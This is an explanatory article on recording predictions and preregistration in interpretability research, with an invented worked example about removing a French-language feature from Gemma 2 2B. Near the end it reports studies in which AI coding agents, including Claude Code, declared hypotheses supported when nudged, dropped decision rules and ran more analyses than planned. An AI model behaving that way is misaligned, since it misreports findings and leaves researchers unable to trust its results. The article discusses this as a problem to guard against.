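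The table also leaves out projects whose authors gave up before writing a paper. The tallies compare each team's results with its own predictions, not with another team's results, so they don't measure replication.

Even a prediction that holds can mislead. Zhu correctly predicted that a measure of interference would stay within a narrow band for even the most unusual pairs of tasks. A later check showed that 75% to 90% of the measured quantity was rounding error, which is much the same for every task. With more precise arithmetic, the values varied by a factor of 3.4. Sheikh predicted that a model trained on repeated solutions would lose its ability to reason after further training, and the result met the criterion for this. But five more updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of the ability, so the paper now describes it as suppressed rather than lost.

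One of Sheikh's failed predictions was more useful than many of the successful ones. The damage had appeared when later training continued to adjust the same adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Sheikh predicted that even if the adapter was merged into the model and a new one was trained, a model trained on repeated solutions would still do at least 5 percentage points worse than one that had seen each solution once. The difference was 0.2 points, which suggests that people who fine-tune a released model this way can avoid most of the damage, at least in ordinary later training.

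## What interpretability researchers advise about exploring and predicting

Agarwal and colleagues could commit to sensible predictions in advance because they had already used 1,000 cases to choose which layers to predict about. Most projects need some exploratory analysis like this, but experienced interpretability researchers disagree about how long it should last and what claims it can support. Their advice draws on many projects, but none of these researchers has measured whether people who follow it publish more reliable findings. Researchers whose projects went well may also credit habits that made no difference.

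### Nanda's stages

Nanda had supervised more than 20 papers when he described his research process in a series of posts in 2025. He divides the work after choosing a problem into three stages: exploration, understanding and distillation. During exploration, the researcher tries to gain information. Understanding begins when the researcher can write down a hypothesis and has some idea what evidence would count for or against it. During distillation, the researcher reduces the findings to a few claims, with enough evidence to persuade a sceptic. Researchers often have to go back a stage.

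Exploration can take more than half of a project, and he suggests making a new plot every few minutes. He thinks newcomers often get stuck because they believe they should already have a hypothesis and a plan. He warns that ordinary hypothesis testing can mislead at this stage, because it seems to depend on the researcher being able to list all the hypotheses. He says most of the probability should normally be on "something I haven't thought of yet".

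Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the date researcher gives 25% credence to "layer 9 stores the starting year", 15% to "layer 9 carries a general signal for a larger number", and 60% to explanations nobody has thought of. A new result has a 90% chance under the first explanation, 30% under the second and, at a guess, 50% under the rest. If the result occurs, credence in the first explanation rises to 39%. It would have risen to 83% if the researcher had considered only the two named explanations, with their credences in the same proportions.

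The 50% is hard to defend, since no one can derive predictions from an unknown explanation. Nanda calls putting explicit numbers on everything "generally overkill", though he finds it useful to ask which of two hypotheses made an observation more likely. He still tells researchers to write down predictions, with their reasons, and review them later.

The two pieces of advice are compatible because the written predictions are mainly for training judgement. Experiments give feedback within hours or days, but it can take months to learn whether a project was worth starting, so researchers get few chances to learn from their choice of projects. Writing down a prediction lets them learn more from each choice. Nanda also suggests predicting a mentor's answer before asking, and a paper's methods and results before reading on.

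How much writing a prediction slows the work also depends on the stage of research. Spending two minutes on a prediction adds 40% to the time for a five-minute plot, but only about 7% to a half-hour experiment. Nanda already recommends stopping to consider alternatives before any experiment longer than half an hour, which would be a natural time to record a prediction.

He recommends informal preregistration for claims too, by which he means keeping track of which results came before the claim and which came after. This is much looser than formal preregistration, but it would stop the date researcher from presenting the morning's plot as a test of an idea that came from that plot.

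In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), the last post in the series, Nanda advises distrusting any exploratory result unless its p-value is below 0.001. If the date researcher's 144 combinations were independent, a false hunch would have a 13% chance of passing that threshold at least once, whereas it would be almost certain to pass the usual 0.05. After 1,000 tries, the chance of passing at 0.001 rises to 63%, so the researcher still needs to know roughly how much they have tried.

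The post also describes an elaborate prediction that misled Nanda himself because it came true for the wrong reason. Before his team had its main evidence, he worked out the algorithm he expected a small network to use. It was based on representation theory, a branch of algebra that describes symmetries with matrices. He felt very confident, but follow-up research found that the network was doing something else that also involved representation theory.

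### The case for stating a hypothesis early

Two Facebook researchers, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability relied too much on intuition. They were especially worried about attractive pictures, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. When Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reset all of a network's weights, many saliency methods still gave nearly the same map. Some maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that doesn't use the network at all. People found the maps convincing because people notice edges too.

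Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to start from intuition and then state a hypothesis that could turn out false. They showed how to strengthen such a hypothesis in steps, using the example of neurons that respond selectively to one feature, such as curves.

| Grade | Hypothesis | Main problem or improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | "Foundation" is too vague to refute |
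| Weak | If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons | Some might exist by chance or have no effect |
| Average | If selectivity is needed for the best accuracy, disabling these neurons will lower it | Names an experiment and a result that would refute it |
| Strong | Disabling a curve neuron lowers accuracy on round objects in proportion to its selectivity; if networks rely more on patterns spread across neurons, removing those patterns does more damage | Sets two explanations against each other |

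A case they cite shows why the step from a weak to an average hypothesis matters. Researchers had found a "sentiment neuron" whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which would have satisfied the weak hypothesis. But when Donnelly and Roegiest disabled the neuron in 2019, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

These grades rate what a hypothesis says, regardless of when it was written. A researcher could run both experiments in the bottom row, see which explanation the results supported, and then write the strong hypothesis. Recording a prediction beforehand can prevent that, but recording the very weak hypothesis would be nearly useless.

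Interpretability has since moved towards experiments that intervene on a network. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) think this research comes closer to the 2020 standard and that its hypotheses are weakly to moderately falsifiable. But they say many claims still fall short because changing a feature affects several behaviours, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or has much the same effect as changing a different feature.

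They illustrate the problem of competing interpretations with an imaginary translation model. In its training data, the only men are doctors and there are no female doctors. A neuron makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article, and a researcher concludes that it detects doctors. It could just as well detect men, which would be harmless. Successful predictions on similar sentences, however many, wouldn't show which interpretation is right, because the two differ only on sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs.

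Casper ranked interpretability research in five tiers of rigour in a 2024 post:

1. **Pontification:** researchers look at results and assert a hypothesis about them.
2. **Basic science:** they use an interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and show that it comes true.
3. **Toy demonstrations:** they do a useful kind of task, but in a convenient or hand-picked case.
4. **Useful engineering:** they do a task better than other methods can, or one that other methods can't do.
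5. **Net safety benefit:** the tool reduces risk more than it helps to make AI more capable.

Casper agrees that asserting hypotheses is a key part of science, but says it isn't good science by itself. His best example of the fourth tier was a 2023 study by Schut and colleagues, who extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing network, and taught them to skilled players.

Recorded predictions matter only for the step from the first tier to the second. The higher tiers measure usefulness, and a tool can be useful even if the explanation of why it works is wrong. The second tier is easy to reach, because even a prediction that would also come true for a random network, like the one about describing SAE features, meets Casper's definition.

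### The case for exploring first

The best argument for exploration is that researchers in a young science don't yet know which hypotheses to test. Chris Olah, who has led much of the field's development, and Adam Jermyn make this argument in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay Anthropic published in March 2024. They point out that a physicist in the 1800s who listed explanations for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics. Testing the listed explanations against one another, however carefully, would not have helped.

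Olah and Jermyn also think that numbers can give a false impression of rigour. Some papers define a measure, assume that it tracks something interesting and then calculate it very precisely. In Olah and Jermyn's own work, a change to the SAE method looked promising in summary statistics until they inspected the features. The change would have passed a preregistered threshold on the wrong measure.

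Their alternative is what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or a product of the instrument. They compare it to an informal version of statistical significance, but for patterns nobody predicted. The cells Robert Hooke saw under a microscope in the 1600s would still have been a real discovery if he had first looked at hundreds of dull objects and not mentioned them.

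The arithmetic supports them on noise. If noise had a one in a billion chance of producing a pattern in a given object, looking at a thousand objects would raise the chance of seeing one to only about one in a million. But the number of objects examined doesn't matter if the pattern comes from something other than noise, as the sensible SAE features from random networks probably did.

Olah and Jermyn admit that it is exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research. They say that researchers must consider every possible source of the structure they see, and they give the example of saliency maps, which can mislead by simply reflecting the original image. Both sides therefore reject the same maps, and in practice a researcher needs a control to find out whether a pattern comes from the network.

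More broadly, Olah thinks machine learning should be more like the natural sciences and put understanding first. Researchers who do this can still make specific, testable claims. *Zoom In*, which he wrote with colleagues at OpenAI, offers three such claims about neural networks as a possible basis for the field.

In a forum discussion about training researchers through fast feedback, one participant used Darwin to make a similar case. When Darwin boarded the *Beagle*, he assumed, like nearly all naturalists, that species were permanent, and it isn't obvious that checking predictions against results would ever have led him to consider that they change. The participant also worried that researchers pressed for clear goals will replace a productive confusion with the nearest concept they can already define.

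But the same participant noted that Darwin tried to predict what rock formations on the voyage would look like before he reached them, which may have helped him notice things that others missed. Another participant, who also worried about defining things too early, called Michael Faraday a counterexample because Faraday got fast feedback from his experiments and was excellent at finding new questions.

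In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview with The Inside View, Nanda said that undirected exploration had led to what felt like his biggest insights. For instance, he looked inside a network that adds numbers on a clock face and found that it used rotations and trigonometry, which he hadn't expected. But he said it is hard to notice what is surprising without some idea of what is going on. He advised having at least two hypotheses and assuming they are probably wrong.

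Nanda's research on the board game Othello shows how an expectation can help. Earlier researchers had trained a network to predict moves and found that it represented the state of the board, but linear probes couldn't read whether a square was black or white. This was odd, because networks usually seem to store such information as directions in their activations. Nanda found that a linear probe worked if it was trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's instead. The network predicts moves for both players, so this distinction is more useful for prediction than black and white.

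### Practising on other people's results

*Research Taste Exercises* (Olah, 2021) proposes exercises for improving research judgement. Olah explains that it often takes months to find out whether an idea is good, so a researcher gets only a few results a year to learn from. The exercises replace these results with feedback that is lower in quality but much more plentiful.

In the first exercise, the researcher lists ideas, asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the disagreements. In the second, the researcher watches for other people trying the same ideas and compares the results with the researcher's expectations. The other exercises are interviewing colleagues about how they choose problems, reading the history of science, and considering how one's own research community might be wrong.

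Recorded predictions would improve the first two exercises. In Nanda's version of the mentor exercise, the researcher rates the ideas privately first, so that the mentor's scores can't influence theirs. The second exercise relies on researchers remembering what they expected, which people do badly once they know the result. Writing a credence beside each idea on the list would fix that, but published results would still over-represent ideas that worked.

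A mentor's ratings are only opinions, so a student who gets better at predicting them will also copy the mentor's mistakes. Olah quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who said that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people whose unpopular ideas failed are less likely to be giving advice. He called the post a rough note that he might not stand by.

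### When to stop exploring, and what to publish

Much of the dispute disappears once everyone accepts that exploring and testing are different activities. Leavitt and Morcos want intuition to come first, and Olah and Jermyn don't object to measuring things when the measure is trustworthy. The remaining disagreement is partly about timing. Leavitt and Morcos say researchers should verify the basis of their intuition each time they extend it, while the forum participant who brought up Darwin thinks important confusions may take years to resolve.

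Nanda is somewhere in between. He tells researchers who have a plausible hypothesis to keep exploring and look for anomalies it doesn't explain. He also wants them to keep trying to disprove their beliefs, and to consider a new project after two days without learning anything. That seems about right for work on a small model, because tests are quick and a failed one needn't end the exploration. The maze team's expectation of two goals made it slow to notice others, which is a reason not to settle on a hypothesis too early.

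People who have tried committing to predictions early report mixed results. One forum author proposed that a network keeps information in its activations only if it needs it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The author committed two predictions to git, one about mazes and one about web traffic, and published a post saying that both had failed. This was a good outcome because the hypothesis was precise. Committing so early would have been less useful with a vague hypothesis, since the author could have reinterpreted a failure.

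Another researcher started writing down predictions only once there was a finding to protect. Further training on Wikipedia had made a search model about 10 percentage points worse on a standard test. The training method might have caused the drop, or the model might have adapted to Wikipedia's topics. The researcher wrote out three hypotheses before training a version on text from the test's own collection, and later called this the most useful preregistration of the year. The researcher also wrote that saving a dated document first is mostly not a formality, though it sounds like one.

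The other disagreement is about whether a blog post may report exploration alone. Casper would put a post that offers only a hypothesis in his lowest tier, whereas Olah and Jermyn want the field to treat qualitative results as first-class. The answer should depend on the claim. A researcher can report that layer 9 stands out in a plot of fifty sentences without having made a prediction, but if they claim from the same plot that "layer 9 stores the starting year", the post belongs in Casper's lowest tier.

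*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* makes a similar distinction. One trustworthy example is enough to show that something can happen, even if the researcher searched hard for it, but a claim that it generally happens needs much more evidence. Nanda asks authors to say how they chose their examples and, ideally, to include some random ones. For the date project, that would mean printing a few random sentences and their patching results beside the clearest examples, so that readers could see how typical the clearest ones were.

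## A prediction routine for a small team, with a worked example

People on both sides of the dispute about exploring accept that a general claim needs a test on data that did not suggest it. A team of two or three can prepare such a test by writing a short note. The routine has eight steps:

1. Decide whether the next analysis is exploration or a test.
2. For a test, write down the hypothesis, the measurement, the control and the decision rule.
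3. Add what each rival hypothesis predicts.
4. State a credence.
5. Save the note somewhere that dates it.
6. Run the analysis.
7. Record the outcome before discussing what it means.
8. Log any change of plan.

The blog post *Pre-Registration for Solo ML Researchers* gives one solo researcher's estimate that the first note takes 30 minutes to write and later ones, which reuse a template, take about 10. A one-line prediction is still enough for quick checks that won't appear in a post.

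### Exploring until there is something to test

The following example, including its results, is invented. A team studies Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, and suspects that one SAE feature, F, makes the model continue text in French.

Features like this exist. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran translations of the same sentences through Gemma 2 2B and two other models, and found features that were far more active in one language than in the rest. Removing a language's top two features made the models much worse at predicting text in that language but hardly affected their predictions in other languages. That experiment measured how well the models predicted existing text, not which language they would write in, so the invented team still has something to find out.

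The team spends Monday exploring. They read the texts that most activate various features and pick eight that seem related to French. They then remove each feature in turn and have the model continue 50 French sentences from the first few words. Removing F has the largest effect, cutting the share of French continuations by 34 percentage points.

None of this needs a note. Everyday Scientist guesses in *The Case for Preregistration in Cell Biology* (2026) that perhaps 90% of lab work needs no preregistration, and suggests that most scientists know intuitively when an experiment will end up as a figure in a paper. A firmer rule is to write a note whenever the team would cite the result as evidence for a claim. The team can't cite the 34-point drop this way, because they picked F for having the biggest drop of the eight. Some of that drop is probably luck, so they should expect a smaller one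 on new prompts.

### What goes in the note

On Tuesday they write this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | F makes the model continue French text in French |
| Data | 200 French sentence openings that nobody has run |
| Measurement | The model writes 30 tokens, always choosing the likeliest. A language-identification program labels the result. Anything it can't label counts as not French |
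| Removal | Subtract whatever part of the layer's activations lies along F's direction |
| Control | Do the same for R, a feature the code picks at random from those about as active as F on Monday's prompts |
| Check | With nothing removed, at least 160 of the 200 continuations must be French, or the test stops |
| Supported if | Removing F lowers French continuations by at least 20 points, and removing R lowers them by less than 5 |
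| Unclear if | F lowers them by at least 5 but less than 20, and R by less than 5 |
| Against if | F and R each lower them by less than 5 |
| No verdict on F if | R lowers them by 5 or more |
| Credence | 70% for "supported" |
| Why it might fail | Other features may carry French too |
| Already tried | Eight features, one layer, 50 prompts. F came top with 34 points |

A detail belongs in the note if the team could otherwise change it after seeing the result. In *How To Properly Preregister A Study*, Joe, Leif and Uri (2017) recommend asking whether leaving something out would make a sceptical reader more suspicious. They are the psychologists behind the registration website AsPredicted, and had seen some plans that were too long and others that were too vague. A literature review or a list of exploratory ideas only makes the important parts harder to find.

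"Removal" needs its own row because it could mean two things. Deng and colleagues take the activations *x* and a feature's direction *d*, scaled to length 1, and compute *x* − (*d*·*x*)*d*, which leaves nothing along that direction. The team could instead subtract only the amount the SAE attributes to F. The first method also removes anything other features contribute along the same direction, so the two methods may produce different drops. If the team didn't choose a method in advance, it could try both and keep the larger drop.

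The control also depends on which text the team uses to measure activity. If R were as active as F on ordinary English text but inactive on French, removing R would change very little and the control would almost certainly pass. Matching the two on French prompts makes the control harder to pass, but it also creates a risk, which the team overlooks, that R is itself a French feature.

The check with nothing removed is meant to catch a broken measurement. *Pre-Registration for Solo ML Researchers* calls this a "trivial pass" and recommends writing down several such conditions with known answers. If the language-identification program labels half of the model's ordinary French continuations as Portuguese, the team should find out before interpreting a drop.

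### Rival hypotheses and a credence

The team then lists other possible explanations. This takes two or three minutes and can show that the planned test is too weak.

| Explanation | Removing F | Removing R | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| F makes the model write French | Large drop | Almost none | The lost continuations become fluent text in another language |
| Removing any active feature damages the output | Large drop | Similar drop | The lost continuations are broken text |
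| Several features share the work | Small drop | Almost none | Removing two French features together does more than the separate drops added up |
| F serves both French and Spanish | Large drop | Almost none | Spanish continuations become rarer too |

The last two come from real findings. In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, Deng and colleagues found that removing the top two French features together harmed French text by more than the sum of their separate effects. In six layers, the second of those features was also among the top two for Spanish.

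While writing the table, the team notices that the first and last rows predict the same result on French prompts, so those prompts can't distinguish between them. The team could add a run on Spanish openings, but they decide to limit their claim instead. If the test succeeds, they will say that F helps the model stay in French, but not that F is specific to French.

The 70% is the probability that both halves of the prediction hold, the large drop for F and the small one for R. It differs from the team's credence in the hypothesis. Suppose they give the hypothesis 75%, and think the test has a 90% chance of success if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. The chance of success is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Success would raise their credence in the hypothesis to 96%, and any other result would lower it to 25%, so the run is worth doing.

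Each person should write down a credence before hearing anyone else's.

### Where to keep it

Any written note protects the team against misremembering what it predicted. Where the team keeps the note matters more for showing other people that the prediction came before the results. The effort estimates in this table are rough guesses.

| Place | Effort | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
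| Shared document | Seconds | Very little, unless the team opens the edit history |
| Team chat channel | Seconds | Nothing directly, though colleagues can vouch for it |
| Fatebook | About a minute | The website's record, if the team shares it |
| Private version control | A minute | A date that the author could have set |
| Public version control | A minute | That the note hasn't changed since someone else copied it |
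| Trusted timestamp | Minutes to set up, then seconds | That this exact file existed by a certain time |
| Public comment | A minute or two | The forum's date, and replies from people who read it |
| AsPredicted or OSF Registries | Ten minutes or more | A dated plan on a site the team doesn't run |

Fatebook is a tool for recording predictions quickly. It keeps predictions private by default, reminds people to settle their questions, and can hide other people's forecasts until a person has made their own. *Fatebook for Slack* describes a version for team chat, where one person posts a question, everyone in the channel can forecast, and each forecaster later gets a Brier score. Fatebook suits one-line predictions better than a full note with a decision rule.

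Version control is convenient because the code is usually there already, but git lets people set dates freely. When a user asked whether this was a bug, the git developer Jonathan Nieder replied that it was "an intentional capability" (Nieder, 2018, *I can do past and feature commits. It is a bug?*). A server can record when it received a signed upload, but readers then have to trust the server.

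A trusted timestamp costs almost nothing and lets the team keep the note private. Starling Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024) compares OpenTimestamps, which ties a file's fingerprint to the Bitcoin ledger, with RFC 3161, a protocol that uses a signature from a timestamping company. Starling Lab generally recommends RFC 3161 unless the project has to avoid trusting anyone.

Neither method shows how many notes a team wrote. A dishonest team could timestamp one note that predicts a drop above 20 points and another that predicts a smaller one, then publish whichever came true. AsPredicted has a similar weakness. The service produces a dated PDF with its own address but has no searchable directory, as ZBW's *AsPredicted* explains. Numbering the notes and publishing them all with the post makes a missing one easier to spot.

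Researchers who register a plan on OSF Registries can publish it immediately or keep it hidden for up to four years, according to the Center for Open Science's *OSF Registries Improve Transparency and Rigor of Research*. OSF stopped accepting new general project folders on 16 November 2026 and will make existing ones read-only after 19 February 2027. Preregistration continues as before, according to the Center for Open Science's *OSF is Changing*, so only teams that kept loose notes in a project folder need a new place for them.

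Recording a prediction in any of these places doesn't prove that the team hadn't already run the test. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way to address this in studies that use language models to label data. Researchers register the analysis, then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. Thomas and colleagues built two tasks with no real effect and looked for settings that produced a false one. About 73% of these settings did not produce a false effect on the next model. In their own preregistered trial, the same was true of six of seven settings.

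The French team couldn't test F on the next model, because F exists only in one SAE. They could instead register a rule for finding a French feature and apply it to the next open model that comes with SAEs. This would be a strong test of a general claim, but a failure wouldn't refute a claim about Gemma 2 2B alone.

### Running the test and reading the result

The team runs the script once. *Pre-Registration for Solo ML Researchers* includes code that stores a fingerprint of the note and won't run if the note has changed. The note's author can get past this check by storing a new fingerprint, so it mainly prevents casual edits.

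Then someone, preferably not the person who ran the script, writes down the numbers and the verdict before anyone discusses the reasons. People and AI systems can both reach conclusions that don't follow from their estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. When they told it to look for supporting results, the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. The agent had mostly left out its decision rule rather than loosened it. In an earlier project, 73 human teams analyzed the same data, and the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

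Here is how the French team would handle three possible results. In all three, 180 of the 200 continuations are French when nothing is removed, so the measurement passes its check.

In a clear success, removing F leaves 128 French continuations, a drop of 26 points, and removing R leaves 178, a drop of 1. The verdict is "supported". If 56 prompts switched away from French and 4 switched to it, the standard error is about 3.4 points and the 95% interval runs from 19 to 33. The team can say that F matters and that the drop met their threshold, but they can't be sure that the effect is above 20 points for prompts of this kind.

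**Both features have an effect.** Removing F lowers French continuations by 31 points, and removing R lowers them by 14. The prediction has failed, and the team can't give a verdict on F. F's effect is more than twice as large as R's, but the team never said what ratio would count. R may have an effect because removing active features damages the output in general, or because R happens to be another French feature.

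Reading the lost continuations will help, since broken text suggests damage and fluent English suggests a second French feature. This reading is exploratory, so for the next test they could write a new note and use fresh prompts. They could also remove 20 random features instead of one, choosing none that are much more active in French than in other languages.

**French continuations drop by 12 points.** Removing F leaves 156 French continuations, and removing R leaves 178. If 30 prompts switched away from French and 6 switched to it, the 95% interval for the drop is about 6 to 18 points. The effect is very unlikely to be zero and unlikely to be as large as 20 points. The prediction was wrong, and the verdict on the hypothesis is "unclear".

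The team could now make this sound like a success by reporting only that F "significantly" lowers French continuations, or by deciding that 10 points would have been a more sensible threshold. Merin (2026) was in a similar position in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, a study of whether language models work out intermediate values without writing them down. Merin had required a gain of 8.25 points in one analysis and got 6.4, but reported the result as unclear instead of doing either of these things.

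A 12-point drop is still informative because it fits an explanation the team had listed beforehand, that several features contribute to the same behavior. So the natural next test is to remove F together with another French feature, G, on 200 more prompts.

### When the plan changes

Suppose the team notices afterwards that nine of the 200 continuations are lists of numbers whether or not the team removes F. Leaving these out is reasonable and raises the drop from 12 points to 13. The team should log the change with its reason and report both figures. Everyday Scientist's sample paragraphs for a cell biology paper do the same, giving a p-value of 0.043 from the planned test and 0.011 from one that the author chose later.

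The team can also plan for some changes. Vaccaro suggests conditional rules, such as making a task easier if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%. The team in the French example could have written that if fewer than 160 continuations were French with nothing removed, they would lengthen the openings and draw 200 new ones. Without such a rule, they might keep redrawing prompts until F did well.

### Keeping score, slowly

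At a credence of 70%, the squared gap is 0.49 for both the 12-point drop and the result in which R also had an effect, but the team learns quite different things from them. The score measures forecasting, so the team should record the verdicts in a separate column.

A small team will learn about its calibration slowly. If its 70% predictions are well calibrated, about 14 out of 20 should come true, but the standard error of the success rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20), or about 10 percentage points. With a hundred predictions, it is still about 5 points. Someone whose 70% predictions come true only 55% of the time would get at least 14 out of 20 right about one time in eight, and would then appear well calibrated or even too cautious.

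If the predictions a team makes with 70% confidence come true only 60% of the time, the team needs about 170 of those predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance threshold. At four a week, that takes ten months. The calculation assumes that the predictions are independent, but five predictions about the same feature tend to succeed or fail together, so the number needed is higher.

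Severe overconfidence shows up sooner. If someone makes ten independent predictions at 90% and five fail, bad luck is a poor explanation, since a calibrated person would do that badly in only about one set of ten in 600. Until the team has recorded more predictions, it will probably learn more from rereading the reasons written down for the failed ones than from comparing two people's Brier scores.

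Some predictions will be impossible to settle, for instance because they depended on what the team would later conclude. Fatebook lets users mark these as "ambiguous". The team should count the ambiguous predictions, because dropping them quietly would let people discard their failures.

### Labels for a blog post

Merin's paper ends with a table of more than 60 analyses, each with its status and outcome. The labels distinguish when Merin fixed the rule for reading each result:

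- **Pre-registered:** Merin froze the thresholds and possible verdicts in a commit before the run.
- **Rule before running:** Merin thought of the analysis after seeing other results, but wrote down how to read it before seeing its own.
- **Exploratory:** the decision rule was in the code before the data, without a frozen preregistration.
- **Pilot:** Merin ran the analysis to design a later test and had no decision rule.

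A forum post can use the same four labels with one change. Most readers take "exploratory" to mean that no prediction was at stake, so it should cover analyses without any rule, and an analysis with a rule in the code can go under "rule before running". If the French team found a 12-point drop and went on to test two features together, their table might look like this:

| Analysis | Status | Result |
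|---|---|---|
| Reading the top texts for 40 features | Exploratory | Eight looked French |
| Removing each of the eight, 50 prompts | Pilot | F had the largest drop, 34 points |
| Removing F, 200 new prompts | Preregistered, 70% | 12 points; unclear, since the threshold was 20 |
| Removing random feature R, same prompts | Preregistered, same note | 1 point; below 5, as predicted |
| Leaving out nine lists of numbers | Exploratory, changed plan | 13 points instead of 12 |
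| Comparing short and long openings, same prompts | Rule before running | 3-point difference; the rule required 10 |
| Removing F and G together, 200 further prompts | Preregistered, 60% | 37 points, against 19 for the separate drops added up; supported, since the rule required 10 more than the sum |

The text above the table can be brief: "We predicted, at 70%, that removing F would lower French continuations by at least 20 points. They fell by 12, which we had decided beforehand to call unclear." The headline claim should then be about the two features together. The team should also state in the post where the notes are and whether anyone outside the team can confirm their dates.

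Merin's table is a good model partly because it includes embarrassing entries. In one analysis, the code required 90% accuracy instead of the planned 50%, and Merin corrected the code after the first run. In another, some results passed a threshold that Merin had set after an earlier study but failed the stricter original one. A reader can discount these results without rejecting the rest of the paper.

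### How the routine goes wrong

A team can easily make predictions that are almost certain to come true. Its Brier score will then look excellent and nearly all its credences will be above 90%, but its notes will never change what it does next. Before saving a note, the team can ask which result would make it drop or weaken the claim. If it can't think of one, the analysis doesn't test the claim.

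When predicted outcomes are vague, the team argues about whether they came true or marks more and more entries "ambiguous". "Removing F will disrupt the model's French" could mean a change of language, bad grammar or a slightly odd word. Joe and colleagues give a similar example from psychology, where a plan to exclude "distracted" participants becomes usable once they are defined as "participants who incorrectly answered at least 2 out of our 3 comprehension checks". A good test is whether a colleague who hasn't seen the project can settle the prediction from made-up numbers.

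Unlogged pilot runs are harder to detect. One sign is a series of suspiciously exact predictions, such as "26 points" followed by a result of 26. Another is an output file older than the note. The simplest safeguard is to have the code log each time it opens the held-out prompts, so nobody has to remember to report a quick look.

A newer problem is that an AI assistant can write the note without anyone reading it. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four AI agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, whereas a single test chosen in advance would give one 5% of the time. They also tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because the set they corrected for depended on the data.

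Gunsilius and colleagues observe that specifying the whole analysis in the prompt would avoid this, but would also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful. A confirmatory test shouldn't have that flexibility, so the team can give the agent the finished note and ask it to run nothing else. They should still count the runs. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, Claude Code produced 2.6 times as many estimates as it had planned, and it exceeded its plan in every run.

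A team can easily check whether a member has read the prediction note by asking them to state the threshold and the credence from memory. An assistant can draft the measurement details, but a person should choose both numbers and write the reason the prediction might fail.

Teams are most likely to skip the prediction note when they are excited, as Turner did before editing channel 55 in the maze network. The team then has to label the most striking result in its post "exploratory" in the status table. They can't write the prediction afterwards, but they can treat the exciting run as a pilot, take ten minutes to write a note, and repeat the analysis on new prompts before they post.
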